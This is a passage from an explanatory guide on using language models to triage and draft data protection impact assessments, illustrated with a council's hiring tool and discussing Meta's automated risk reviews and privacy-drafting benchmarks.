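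The questions should require numerical answers where possible. A team can answer "Does the project affect many people?" in whatever way suits it, but someone can later check its answer to "How many people's data will the tool process in a year?" against the tool's logs.

The third test is whether any answers are missing, vague or inconsistent. The software must never treat an empty field as "no". If the human resources department does not know whether the vendor uses job applications to improve its product, the software should send the project to a reviewer or return the form to the team. It should do the same with a description such as "AI to improve recruitment", which could mean anything from a spelling checker to automated rejection of candidates.

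Language models are well suited to finding contradictions because they can compare a form with hundreds of pages of contracts and manuals. Suppose the form for the hiring tool says the tool will process no health data, but the vendor's manual says it reads cover letters, which may mention an illness. The model only has to show a reviewer both passages, not determine which document is right.

A model can miss contradictions too, and it cannot find one if every document leaves out the same fact. The test reduces the number of badly described projects that pass, but it cannot confirm that a description is true.

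### One-way automation

One-way automation can apply to all three tests. Software may raise a project's risk class on its own, but only a person may lower it. This is because a reviewer can correct a mistaken increase with little lost time, but if the software mistakenly lowers a dangerous project's class, no reviewer sees the project and the people affected bear the harm. The rule also fits the guidelines, under which a controller should document why it decided against a DPIA when a project meets the criteria for one.

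A team may seek a lower class for its project by asking for one, resubmitting the form with more reassuring answers, or invoking an exemption, for example because an earlier DPIA covered very similar processing. The software can point out that an exemption may apply, but a person has to confirm it. Until then, the project keeps the highest class it has had.

Sending a project to a reviewer whenever any check flags it leads to extra reviews, because a single false alarm is enough. Suppose the council registers 200 projects a year, of which 160 are harmless and 40 need review. Three checks examine each project independently, and each raises a false alarm for 5% of harmless projects. The chance that at least one check flags a given harmless project is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, which means about 23 unnecessary reviews a year. At 20 minutes each, they would take less than eight hours in total.

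The alternative is to let reassuring results cancel an alarm, for example by sending a project to a reviewer only if at least two of the three checks flag it. That would reduce the unnecessary reviews to about one a year. But suppose each check flags 80% of the projects that need review. With one-way automation, such a project passes only if all three checks miss it, which happens in 0.2³, or 0.8%, of cases. Under the majority rule, it also passes if only one check flags it, so the proportion rises to 10.4%. Of the council's 40 such projects, about four would pass without review each year, compared with one every three years under one-way automation.

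| Rule | Unnecessary reviews per year | Projects wrongly passed per year |
|---|---|---|
| One-way automation: any alarm leads to review | 23 | 0.3 |
| Majority: at least two alarms lead to review | 1 | 4.2 |

These figures somewhat overstate how well one-way automation works, because real checks are not independent. All three rely on the same form, so one false answer can make them all wrong at once. Adding more checks therefore protects less than calculated.

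The number of unnecessary reviews also grows with the number of projects. A company with 20,000 harmless projects a year and the same error rates would face about 2,850 unnecessary reviews, or some 950 hours of work. If reviewers find that nearly every alarm of a certain kind is false, they will begin to dismiss such alarms without reading the case. The organisation should then have a person correct the rule that produces the alarms, because letting the software cancel them would save the same time but remove the protection.

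### Language models in triage at Uber and HERE

*Automating Technical Privacy Reviews Using LLMs*, a conference talk by Bennati and Bozdag (2024), describes how Uber and the mapping company HERE Technologies have used language models for this work. Large technology companies can have thousands of developers who frequently release small pieces of software, too many for a small team of privacy engineers to review. Poor documentation makes this worse, because reviewers spend time on projects that turn out to be harmless or overlook serious problems that nobody wrote down.

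The companies used language models to judge whether a project's documentation was complete and to sort projects into high and low risk. GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) achieved the best reported result, an accuracy of up to 90%, using prompts that contained detailed decision trees, but at a high cost. Bennati and Bozdag concluded that the models were suited to triage but not to full reviews or to fixing problems without supervision, because the models struggled to reach factual and logical conclusions.

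The talk's summary gives no separate rate for high-risk projects that skip review, which is the most important error in triage. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 projects are high-risk. A model with 90% accuracy makes 100 mistakes. If they are all false alarms, reviewers get 100 extra cases and nobody is harmed. But a model that labels every project low-risk is also 90% accurate, and it lets all 100 high-risk projects pass without review.

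GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model would probably do better at both triage and full reviews. An organisation still needs to measure the two errors separately on its own projects, and to know where the correct answers in its test come from. If they come from earlier human decisions, a high score shows that the model agrees with the reviewers, including on any type of risk they habitually overlooked.

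Using the model to judge whether documentation is complete is safer than using it to label risk. If the model wrongly finds a description incomplete, the team has to add a paragraph, and if it wrongly finds one complete, the project still has to clear the hard triggers and the score. But a wrong "low risk" label can end the review altogether, unless one-way automation prevents that label from cancelling other alarms.

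### Meta's risk review

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has automated risk reviews on a far larger scale. Its reviewers used to assess almost every new feature for risks such as privacy violations, harm to minors and the spread of misleading content. In 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reported that, according to internal documents, the company would soon automate up to 90% of all risk assessments.

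Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases receives an "instant decision". The decision identifies risks and sets requirements, which the team must verify it has met before launch. Human review, previously the default, became an exception for cases such as projects with new risks or teams that wanted more feedback, and NPR reported that the product teams would decide when to ask for it. According to the documents, Meta was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods. Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would continue to make decisions about products and data in the EU.

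Current and former employees objected. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company judges them on other things, such as how quickly they launch products. He said that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. A former executive expected that launching products faster with less scrutiny would create higher risks. Another former employee called the change almost self-defeating, because outsiders who scrutinize Meta's products regularly find problems the company should have taken more seriously.

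Not everyone quoted was opposed. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, said a company that wants both speed and quality needs more AI because people can only do so much in a given time. Harbath added that people also have to check the systems.

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and would still use human expertise for novel and complex issues. It also said it audited the automated decisions on projects that no person had assessed. Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for product, told employees that the aim was to simplify decision-making.

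Most changes to an app may well be trivial, so the 90% figure does not by itself show that the triage is bad. A system that passed all the trivial changes and nothing else would be excellent. The weakness is that the product team controls so much of the process. It supplies the answers, verifies its own compliance and, according to NPR, decides whether a person should look at the project. Meta says it automates only low-risk decisions, but someone must first identify those correctly, and that judgement starts from the team's own answers. Audits could reveal how often that judgement is wrong, but they take place after the decision.

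Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, raise a different objection in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* They argue that AI reproduces patterns from its training and therefore cannot identify new risks, which is a main purpose of risk assessment. A model trained on Meta's past decisions would also reproduce the company's past tolerance for risk. If Meta had approved chatbots that held sexual conversations with children, the model would learn to approve similar products. They add that an assessment has to consider the social setting as well as the technology. For example, before letting advertisers select racial groups for housing adverts, Facebook should have examined the discriminatory effect.

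Current models can suggest harms that no earlier assessment mentions, so the claim that AI cannot identify new risks is too strong. The argument about past approvals is stronger, because an organisation that trains or tests its triage software on its own earlier decisions will tend to preserve its earlier standard, good or bad. The council would have the same problem if its past assessments had all treated recruitment software as routine. One remedy is to also test the software on cases that regulators or courts have since found harmful.

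In Meta's own account, *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (March 2026), Protti writes that the company conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. AI prefills documents, brings up the relevant legal requirements, and scans product proposals and code for problems before testing begins. In most cases AI does a first pass, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new and high-impact cases. People write the rules for how Meta uses the AI.

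This sounds more cautious than the 2025 documents, but it is compatible with them. Protti does not specify whether experts double-check every project or only a sample, or whether they do so before launch. The post also describes manual processes as the fallback, which agrees with what NPR reported. It gives no error rates or audit results. Even a low error rate matters at this scale. If 20,000 projects a year passed without human review and 1% had a serious problem, that would be 200 projects.

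### What the FTC order requires of people at Meta

A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order limits how Meta can review its products. In 2019, the FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that the company, then named Facebook, had violated an earlier privacy order. The settlement led to the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), which binds the company until at least 2040.

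Meta must conduct a privacy review before it introduces any new or modified product, service or practice. The review must assess the risks to users' information, the safeguards, and whether users receive sufficient notice and, if necessary, give consent. Meta must document the decision, such as approval, conditional approval or rejection.

If a project presents a material risk, Meta must also write a fuller report. The order's examples include completely new products, products for minors, and products that involve health, financial or biometric data. The report must list any known safeguards Meta decided not to use, with the reason for each. These examples work like hard triggers, but they require a longer report and not necessarily a human reviewer.

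The order does not state that a person must conduct the privacy review. Elsewhere it does mention human work: to monitor outside app developers, Meta must use measures that include "ongoing manual reviews and automated scans". The absence of similar words in the part on new products suggests that software may carry out those reviews, provided it really assesses the risks. The order does require people at other points:

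- Qualified employees, including the chief privacy officer for product, must run the privacy programme. Every quarter they send the chief executive and an outside assessor a report that discusses the material risks and lists all privacy decisions.
- The independent assessor must examine the whole programme every two years and identify specific evidence, such as sampling, tests and interviews. The findings may not rest mainly on what management says.
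- A committee of independent directors must meet at least four times a year and speak with the assessor without management present.
- The chief executive and the responsible employees must certify every quarter that the programme complies with the order. The FTC's fact sheet on the settlement notes that this exposes the chief executive personally to civil and criminal penalties.

None of these people has to look at a particular project before launch. The chief executive may base the certification on personal knowledge, statements from knowledgeable staff and summaries of the quarterly reports. If Meta conducts 20,000 privacy reviews a year, each quarterly list contains about 5,000 decisions, too many for anyone to consider individually.

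The order therefore holds people accountable for the review system but lets Meta decide which cases they see. Whether automated reviews comply will depend largely on the assessor, who has to judge how effective they are. The order covers only the privacy, confidentiality and integrity of user information, so it does not regulate how Meta checks whether a feature could spread falsehoods.

### Self-serving answers, split projects and later changes

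The people who fill in a triage form usually want their project to go ahead, and they can influence the result without lying. For example, if a human resources department is asked whether its hiring tool makes decisions about applicants, it can honestly answer "no" because a recruiter decides whom to hire. A better question is what happens to an applicant whom the tool ranks last out of 200. If nobody will read that application, the tool has in effect rejected the applicant.

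Instant decisions also tempt teams to change their answers and try again when they learn that a project needs review, and after a few attempts they will know which answers lead to a pass. The software should keep every version of the form and show reviewers what changed. With one-way automation, the new answers take effect only once a person has accepted them.

Teams can also avoid review by splitting a project into parts, deliberately or because they develop software in small steps. Suppose the human resources department registers a program that reads applications and enters each person's qualifications and years of experience in a table. The department later registers a second program that lets recruiters give each column a weight and sort the table. Neither form mentions scoring. Each project concerns applicants, who may count as vulnerable, so each meets one of the nine criteria. Together,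 the two programs rank applicants, so they also meet the evaluation criterion, which triggers a DPIA.

To prevent this, the software can search for earlier projects that involve the same people, data or vendor, and apply the tests to the new and earlier projects together. It will produce some false links, since half the council's projects may use the same document system, and a person has to remove these. The GDPR allows one assessment to cover a set of similar processing operations with similar high risks, so the combined project does not need a separate DPIA for each part.

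Changes after clearance are harder to catch because people may not think of them as a new project. The Article 29 Working Party lists changes that can require a DPIA, including a new purpose, new kinds of data, new recipients and different security measures. The context can also change, for example if automated decisions begin to affect people more significantly. A clearance should therefore apply only to the version and the facts on the form, and end when any of them changes.

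Software can monitor some of this by detecting a new version number or an amended contract and running the three tests again. It is much less likely to detect that recruiters who used to read every application now stop after the top 20. The tool and the contract have not changed, but the ranking now determines who gets considered. The council has to learn this from people or from records of which applications recruiters opened.

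### How the council's projects come out

The human resources department registers the hiring tool and states that its purpose is to help recruiters find suitable applicants faster. It reports that the tool scores people, will process no health data, and will cover about 2,000 applicants a year. The first test is enough to send the project to a full DPIA. The tool matches the council's own hard trigger for scoring people and at least two of the nine criteria. The number of applicants also exceeds the council's large-scale threshold of 1,000.

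The software does not need to calculate a score, but it should still run the third test because the results will help whoever reviews the DPIA. The test finds a conflict between the answer on health data and the manual's statement that the tool reads cover letters. It also finds that the form omits what happens to low-ranked applicants.

The head of human resources then asks for an exemption, because another council has already done a DPIA for the same product. This is a request to lower the risk class, so a person has to decide it. That person should be outside the project and have the authority to refuse, such as the head of legal services, and should ask for the DPO's advice first. The guidelines allow municipal authorities that set up similar camera systems to share one DPIA, but an organisation that uses a product remains responsible for assessing its own use. The head of legal services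 refuses the exemption because nobody has yet checked whether the two councils use the tool in the same way.

The leaflet translator passes without a reviewer because it handles no residents' data, meets none of the nine criteria and scores two points out of twelve, and the vendor's documents match the form. The software records the answers, the version and the date, and the project can start, although the DPO may still pick it for the quarterly sample. The clearance ends if the council later lets residents type their own questions into the translator, because some residents will write about their health or debts.

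## Automated drafting: what it gets right and what a person must check

After triage, the hiring tool needs a full DPIA, so the council's software now drafts one. Language models are good at finding facts in documents and answering specific questions about them, but weaker at identifying risks that nobody has asked about, especially risks to people's ability to see, correct or contest what a system records about them. A reviewer should therefore look for omissions first, then check what the draft contains.

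Automated drafting has become fairly routine. In September 2026 the IAPP, an international association of privacy professionals, published Ebiseni's *AI Use Toolkit*, a library of ready-made prompts for privacy work.

### A drafting process in five steps

De and Imine (2026), in *A Human-LLM Teaming Framework for Privacy Risk Analysis*, describe how a language model and an expert can share the work of analysing privacy risks. They build on PRIAM, a 2016 method for this analysis. In PRIAM, the analyst first gathers information on the system, the people and organisations involved, the data, the possible sources of risk, the weaknesses in privacy protection, the feared events and the harms that could follow. The analyst then draws harm trees, which are diagrams that trace each harm back to the events and weaknesses that could cause it, and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is.

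In De and Imine's framework, the model drafts each of these parts from documents. The expert checks whether the draft is accurate, consistent, complete and supported by evidence, and tells the model what to correct or investigate. They repeat this until the expert is satisfied and finalises the part. Later parts build on the finalised version.

Adapted to the council's DPIA, the process has five steps:

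1. The software collects the documents, such as the vendor's manual, the security report, the draft contract and the triage form, and records the version and date of each.
2. It extracts the facts for each field of the form and attaches the passage that each fact comes from.
3. It labels every statement as documented, inferred or unknown.
4. It proposes risks and safeguards, and lists the facts on which each one depends.
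5. It hands over the draft with a list of open questions, each addressed to someone who can answer it.

The software should pause after the third step until a person has approved the description. If the description does not mention that the tool scores each applicant, the software is unlikely to propose risks from wrong scores. Approval may take a day or two, but waiting for it is quicker than rebuilding a list of risks based on a wrong description.

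De and Imine illustrate their framework with a hypothetical Indian welfare scheme that pays women in digital rupees issued by the central bank. The model sorts the scheme's data into five categories and reports that the documents do not establish how long anyone keeps the data. The expert asks the model why it rated transaction data highly sensitive and asks it to distinguish single transactions from a person's transaction history. The model replies that a record of the amount, place, merchant and purpose can reveal someone's economic circumstances and behaviour, and it adds transaction history as a separate category.

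The illustration covers only one part of PRIAM, the description of the data. De and Imine did not test whether an expert with a model does better than an expert alone, and leave that to future work. Their framework is a sensible way to organise drafting, but nobody has yet shown that it improves the result.

### Facts, inferences and unknowns

The labels from the third step tell a reviewer what kind of check each statement needs.

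| Statement in the council's draft | Label | Basis | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool reads cover letters | Documented | The vendor's manual | Opens the passage and checks that the manual describes the version on offer |
| A recruiter checks every ranking | Documented, but only as the vendor's advice | The vendor's manual | Finds out what the council's recruiters will do |
| Some cover letters reveal an illness | Inferred | Applicants often explain gaps in their careers | Asks the recruiters whether this happens |
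| How long the council will keep the scores | Unknown | No document mentions it | Asks human resources to set a period |

A simple program can catch invented quotations by checking that each quoted passage occurs word for word in the document, but it cannot confirm that the passage supports the statement. For example, the sentence about recruiters is in the manual, but it describes what the vendor recommends to its customers.

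Models are well suited to extracting facts. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared general-purpose models with six specialised tools. The models found substantially more contradictions within privacy policies and did better at regulatory analysis and at intermediate tasks such as extracting structured data from the text.

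Documents describe how a system is supposed to work, so an organisation with records of its actual data flows should give the software those as well. *From Legalese to Logic* (Kirti and Shivalingaiah, 2026) describes a workflow at Meta in which a language model helps engineers break a privacy requirement into tasks and trace the datasets it affects. It also tracks whether the engineers have interpreted the requirement, implemented it, or verified that it works. The council could add "verified" to the three boxes for a safeguard's status in the EDPB's form.

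The form has to allow "unknown" as an answer, because a model that must fill every field will usually write something plausible. A reviewer should be suspicious of a full DPIA draft with no unknowns, particularly if the software had only the vendor's documents.

### Precision, recall and F1

Tests of drafting software usually compare the risks it lists with those listed by experts. Suppose the council's experts find ten risks in a project, and the software lists eight, four of which the experts also found.

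- Precision is the share of the software's risks that match: 4 / 8 = 0.50.
- Recall is the share of the experts' risks that the software found: 4 / 10 = 0.40.
- F1 combines the two: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.40 / 0.90 = 0.44.

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. If software listed 100 risks, including all ten correct ones, it would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.10 and an F1 of 0.18.

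Recall matters more than precision in drafting, because a reviewer can delete an irrelevant risk in a minute, while a missing one may go unnoticed until it harms someone. An organisation that chooses software by F1 score alone treats these two errors as equally bad.

### PIA-Bench

Zheng, Mai and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of automated drafting so far, *PIA-Bench*. They collected 499 PIAs published by US federal agencies and kept the 73 in which they could cleanly separate the agency's risk analysis from its system description. They extracted 451 risks and 831 mitigations from these to serve as the answer key.

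Five language models then received the descriptions without the analysis. For each system, a model could list up to ten risks and ten mitigations, with a supporting quotation from the description. Another model, GPT-5.5, decided which items matched the agency's. The table shows the results when the models were instructed to reason step by step.

| Model | Precision, risks | Recall, risks | F1, risks | F1, mitigations |
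|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

For comparison, Zheng and colleagues scored each agency's analysis against the analysis of another system chosen at random. These mismatched pairs still had an F1 of just under 0.2 for both risks and mitigations, because many PIAs mention the same general problems. The best model scored about twice as high, so it used the description, but it still missed more than half of the agencies' risks. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models are not yet suitable for automating formal PIAs.

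GPT-5.4 mini had the best F1, but Llama-3.1-8B found slightly more of the risks. An organisation that cared mainly about recall might have preferred Llama, even though it would have had to delete more irrelevant risks.

Across all five models, the systems missed 91% of the risks about barriers to accessing, correcting or challenging information, but only 31% of those about security breaches and unauthorised access. These figures cover the 181 risks that each fell under only one topic. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models recognise common, clearly defined security problems more reliably than risks to individual rights.

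The design of the test may also have contributed. The models received information on the system's context, purpose, legal basis, types of data, operations, recipients, retention periods and technology. None of these covers how people can see or correct their records, so the models may often have had little to read on the subject. An experienced assessor would probably have noticed the gap and asked about it. PRIAM has a field for this, called intervenability, which covers what people can do about the data others hold on them. In De and Imine's illustration, the model entered "unknown" in this field for all five categories of data, and a reviewer who sees that can ask for the missing information.

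PIA-Bench tested only five small models, so it is a limited measure of what drafting software can do today. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably score higher, although nobody appears to have published such results. Within the test, size helped less than one might expect. Doubling the size of the Qwen model raised its F1 for risks by 0.10 with a plain prompt, but by only 0.03 when the models reasoned step by step.

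The answer key is also imperfect. If an agency overlooked a risk, or preferred not to publish it, a model that found it scored lower on precision. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* reports that in a similar test, models found plausible security threats missing from a list of 745 known threats to 24 systems. The limit of ten items further lowered the scores, because the agencies listed more than eleven mitigations per system on average.

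Finally, a model judged the matches, with instructions to reject any doubtful pair. Zheng and colleagues checked the extraction of the answer key against human annotations and found it accurate, but they describe no such check of the matches. Other evidence on how well models' judgements agree with people's is mixed. *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges (2025)* found only weak to moderate correlations (0.24 to 0.68) between models' and people's judgements of privacy and helpfulness. In a test of legal questions described below, a human reviewer agreed with a model's verdict in all 50 cases checked, but that model had explicit criteria for each answer. Deciding whether two sentences describe the same risk is probably between these tasks in difficulty.

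### Tests on narrower questions

Models have done much better at rating a given text against a given rule. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) used 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk AI systems, including some for hiring. For each excerpt, three people with legal training rated from 1 to 5 how likely the system was to comply with one article of the AI Act. Ten models then rated the same excerpts. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median rating on 113 of the 120.

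The experts agreed only moderately with each other. They scored one excerpt on credit scoring 1, 5 and 5, so a rating close to their median is not always right. Some models were also too lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini rated compliance higher than the experts on 54% of the excerpts and lower on only 2%. Asking GPT-4o to be harsh and critical made it less lenient but also less accurate in other respects. Newer models such as GPT-5 showed almost no bias toward leniency. A language model wrote all the excerpts, and real documentation may be harder to judge.

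Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, asked newer systems 110 open questions about the AI Act. GPT-5.5, with a simple search of the Act's text, met every criterion for a correct answer on 89% of the questions. The best of five purpose-built assistants reached 90%. Only two of the five beat all the general-purpose systems on the overall score, which also covered references, length, tone and speed. An organisation should therefore not assume that a product sold for compliance work is better than a general model.

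The remaining errors were often omissions. On a question about when a provider may use sensitive data to detect bias in an AI system, most answers failed because they did not mention compliance with data protection law. The assistants also tended to cite the right article but the wrong paragraph, or no paragraph at all. The test used the law as it stood on 1 May 2026, before the July amendment, so an answer that the FRIA duty starts in August 2026 would have been correct in the test but is wrong now.

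*Privy* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model helps people who are not privacy experts. In the study, 24 people who work on AI products each identified three privacy risks in a product idea and proposed safeguards. Half used a template with a list of privacy risks, and the other half used an interactive version in which GPT-4.1 offered suggestions. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the reports without knowing which version had produced them.

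The experts preferred the reports from the group with the model on every measure. On a six-point scale, the risks in those reports averaged 5.1 for relevance, against 4.1 for the template group, and the safeguards scored 4.4 for addressing the risks, against 3.4. Each participant chose only three risks, so the study measures the quality of the listed risks, not how many important ones were missing. Participants found both versions equally useful, so users' satisfaction is a poor guide to the quality of a draft.

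Another approach is to have several models discuss a system. In the card game LINDDUN GO, privacy experts and developers discuss whether the type of threat described on each card applies to a system. *PILLAR (2024)* describes a tool that simulates this discussion with several models. Bissoli, Mollaeefar and Ranise (2026), in *Benchmarking the effectiveness of multi-agent LLMs in collaborative privacy threat modeling*, found that a simulated discussion can identify threats more accurately and completely than a single model. Models that ran on the organisation's own computers did about as well as commercial ones, which is useful if the vendor's documents are confidential. However, the test used only three scenarios, according to the published code in stfbk's *PILLAR Go Evaluation Framework*.

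Results are weaker when automated drafts are compared with the work of experienced people. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 lists of threats from six tools with lists by novices and experts. The tools did poorly overall, and worst on the threats that experts had found. Prompt choice affected the results about as much as model choice.

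These tests used different models and measures, so their scores are not directly comparable, but the models did best when given a definite question and a text that contained the answer, and worst when they had to identify what could go wrong without such guidance. An organisation can therefore give its software a list of questions for each project instead of asking it to "list the risks". For example, if the list includes "How can an applicant find out why the tool gave them a low rank?", the draft is much less likely to omit that subject.

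### What to check first

Before reading the draft's list of risks, the reviewer should take ten minutes to write down what could go wrong for an affected person at each stage. In the council's case, the stages are applying, being ranked, being rejected and complaining afterwards. Comparing this list with the draft will reveal omissions that are easy to miss in fluent text. Writing the list first also gives the reviewer some protection against automation bias. One participant in Lee and colleagues' study wrote down ideas before looking at the model's for that reason.

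The reviewer should next check every safeguard that lowers a risk rating and every inference on which a low rating depends, because errors that make a project look safer are the most likely to let a harmful one through. The reviewer should also ask whether each safeguard would solve the particular problem. For example, encrypting applications does not help an applicant whom the tool has misjudged. In PIA-Bench, models scored slightly better on mitigations than on risks, perhaps because standard measures such as encryption appear in so many assessments. But in *Privy*, where experts judged whether the safeguards would work, the experts rated the safeguards lower than the risks.

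Someone with legal training should then check the references to the law, including paragraph numbers and dates. A reviewer who only confirms that Article 27 of the AI Act exists will not notice that the draft gives the old deadline.

The council can check security later, but it cannot skip it. Security was the most common topic in PIA-Bench, making up about 35% of the risks. At a miss rate of 31%, the models would miss about 11 security risks for every 100 risks of all kinds. An IT specialist is the best person to look for these, since a recruitment manager would probably miss the same ones.

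Documented facts with a confirmed quotation need the least attention. The reviewer should open the source of every fact that could change the outcome, and can check a few of the others at random.

A general request to "check for mistakes" does not replace this work. Virgolin and colleagues also ran their test with a follow-up message that warned the assistant its answer might contain invented content and asked it to think again. The weakest general-purpose system rose from 71% to 77% fully correct answers, but GPT-5.5 with web search fell from 89% to 85%. This version of the test also began with a longer conversation, so the message may not explain the whole change. In De and Imine's illustration, the expert asks for the evidence behind a particular rating instead of making a general request.

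### Testing the software on past assessments

The council can find out how well its software works with its own forms and projects by having the software redraft assessments that people have already completed. Published tests cannot measure this.

The council first chooses 20 to 30 past assessments of different kinds. For each one, it gathers the documents that existed before the assessment and removes any passages that discuss risks. This takes some effort, and Zheng and colleagues could not do it reliably for 361 of their 499 documents. The council must also make sure the software cannot find the finished assessment in its files, or the test will measure only copying.

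Two people then prepare the answer key. They start with the risks in the old assessment, and each independently adds any it missed, including problems that later emerged in complaints or incidents. They discuss their differences and mark the risks whose omission would be a material error. They write down in advance what counts as a match. For example, "the tool may be unfair" should not match "the tool ranks people with career breaks too low", because the first is too vague to lead to a safeguard.

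The software drafts each assessment three times because its output varies. A person can decide which risks in a draft match those in the answer key, or a model can do so using explicit criteria while a person checks a sample, including cases where the model's result changed between runs. As a baseline, the council can score each draft against the answer key for an unrelated project. A draft for the hiring tool is too generic if it scores almost as well against the answer key for a parking permit system as against its own.

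Suppose the council tests 24 assessments with 150 risks between them, and an average run produces these results:

| Topic | Risks in the answer key | Found by the software | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security breaches | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Too much data, or data kept too long | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| Wrong or unfair results | 36 | 18 | 50% |
| Access, correction and contesting | 24 | 4 | 17% |
| All topics | 150 | 88 | 59% |

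Overall recall was 59%, but it was lowest for access, correction and contesting, so the council could require a person to write that part from scratch, however good the draft looks. For security, it could let an IT specialist add to the software's list.

If the drafts contained 200 risks, their precision would be 88 / 200, or 44%. But some of the other 112 may be real risks that everyone had overlooked. If the two experts accept 30 of them and add them to the answer key, precision rises to 118 / 200, or 59%, and recall to 118 / 180, or 66%. The new recall is too high, because the answer key now includes the software's discoveries but still lacks any risks that both the software and the experts missed. The council should therefore report both figures.

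The council can then try to improve the software, for example by adding a question to the form about contesting results. It should develop changes on half of the assessments and measure their effect on the other half, because otherwise it may only be fitting the software to those particular assessments. It should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model or the council changes its prompts or form. Past assessments are a poor guide to how the software will handle new kinds of projects, so the council also needs to check a sample of live cases.

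### The council's draft

The draft for the hiring tool lists twelve risks. Seven concern security, such as stolen applications or a vendor employee who looks at files without permission, and the draft matches each with a suitable safeguard. The other five cover retention, excessive data and unfair scores. The draft does not explain how applicants can contest a ranking. The vendor supplied a detailed security report but nothing about complaints, so the software had no material on that subject.

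The recruitment manager reviewing the draft imagines an applicant with ten years of experience. The tool misreads the dates on her CV and counts only one year, so it ranks her 180th out of 200. She receives a standard rejection and has no way of knowing that software ranked her or that it made a mistake. If she complains anyway, nobody knows who should answer or whether the tool can score her application again, and by then the council may have filled the post.

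The manager adds this as a new risk and sends four questions back with the draft:

- Human resources has to decide how the council will tell applicants about the ranking, and who will handle objections.
- The vendor has to explain whether recruiters can correct a misread CV and obtain a new score.
- The legal team has to determine what the council must show applicants who ask for their data, including their score.
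- The head of recruitment has to decide whether the council can wait a few days between rejecting applicants and filling a post.

The GDPR gives applicants the right to access their data and to have errors in it corrected. The council will need the answers again for the FRIA and for any questions that arise from the EDPB's 2027 enforcement action.

The vendor replies that the tool cannot rescore a single application. Human resources therefore proposes that a recruiter read the full application of anyone who objects within ten days of a rejection, and that the council not fill the post before then. This will slow hiring, so the chief executive has to know before approving the project. The software can redraft the section from these answers, but the manager must check that the new text does not present the planned safeguard as one already in place.

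## Reusing evidence from earlier assessments

The council's software can fill in much of the hiring tool's DPIA from one that another council made for the same product. This saves work but carries over any mistakes in the older document and any details that are now out of date. Software can reuse a fact without human review if it can check the fact against a current source. A test result needs closer checking because it holds only for the version of the system and the group of people tested. A person should always reconsider any conclusion taken from the earlier assessment.

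### Facts, test results and conclusions

Facts, such as where a vendor stores job applications, are the easiest evidence to reuse because software can compare them with the current contract and a person can confirm each one in a minute.

A test result can be correct and still mislead another organisation. Suppose the vendor's test found that the tool ranked 12% of suitable applicants with a career break too low for recruiters to notice, compared with 3% of other suitable applicants. One in ten people in the test had a career break, so the overall error rate was 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 3% = 3.9%. If four in ten of the council's applicants have had one, the council should expect an error rate of 0.4 × 12% + 0.6 × 3% = 6.6%. The council can calculate this only if the vendor supplies the separate rates for the two groups.

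Conclusions are the hardest to reuse because they depend on the organisation's alternatives as well as on the system, so they can differ between two councils that use the same tool in the same way. Suppose the other council receives 9,000 applications a year and found machine ranking proportionate because its recruiters could not read them all in time. The council in this case receives 2,000, and its recruiters might manage without a ranking. Pandit and Rintamäki quote the European Data Protection Supervisor's definition of necessity, which includes whether a measure is less intrusive than other ways of achieving the same goal.

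Conclusions rest on more facts than test results do, and any of those facts may be out of date. Suppose each fact in an old assessment has a 98% chance of still being true, and the facts change independently. If a test result depends on five facts, the chance that all five still hold is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. For a conclusion that depends on 20 facts, the chance is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. A conclusion may still hold when one of its facts is out of date, but someone has to work out whether it does.

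### What the law allows

Article 35(1) of the GDPR lets one DPIA cover several processing operations if both the operations and their risks are similar. The council could probably use one DPIA for ranking job applicants to its libraries and to its parks department. Using the same tool to choose employees for promotion would need its own assessment of the risks, because the tool would process appraisals as well as applications, and a mistake could hold back someone who has worked there for years.

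Under Article 35(11), the controller must, where necessary, review whether the processing still follows the DPIA, at least when the risk changes. The risk can change at any time, so an annual reminder is not enough to meet this duty. The review must also compare the DPIA with what the organisation does in practice, which software cannot establish by comparing documents.

The AI Act permits reuse more explicitly. Article 27(2) applies the FRIA duty to the first use of a high-risk system and allows a deployer, in similar cases, to rely on earlier FRIAs or on impact assessments by the provider. If any element of the FRIA changes or goes out of date while the system is in use, the deployer must update it. The Act does not define "similar cases" or make clear whether a deployer may rely on another deployer's FRIA. The safer reading is that the council may use another council's FRIA as a source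 but must confirm that each part is true of its own recruitment.

Under Article 27(4), if a DPIA already meets some of the FRIA duties, the FRIA "shall complement" that DPIA. Pandit and Rintamäki point out that the Act does not explain this further. They suggest it could mean either completing the DPIA first and using it as a starting point for the FRIA, or doing both together. The second approach avoids a gap between the two documents during which the facts may change.

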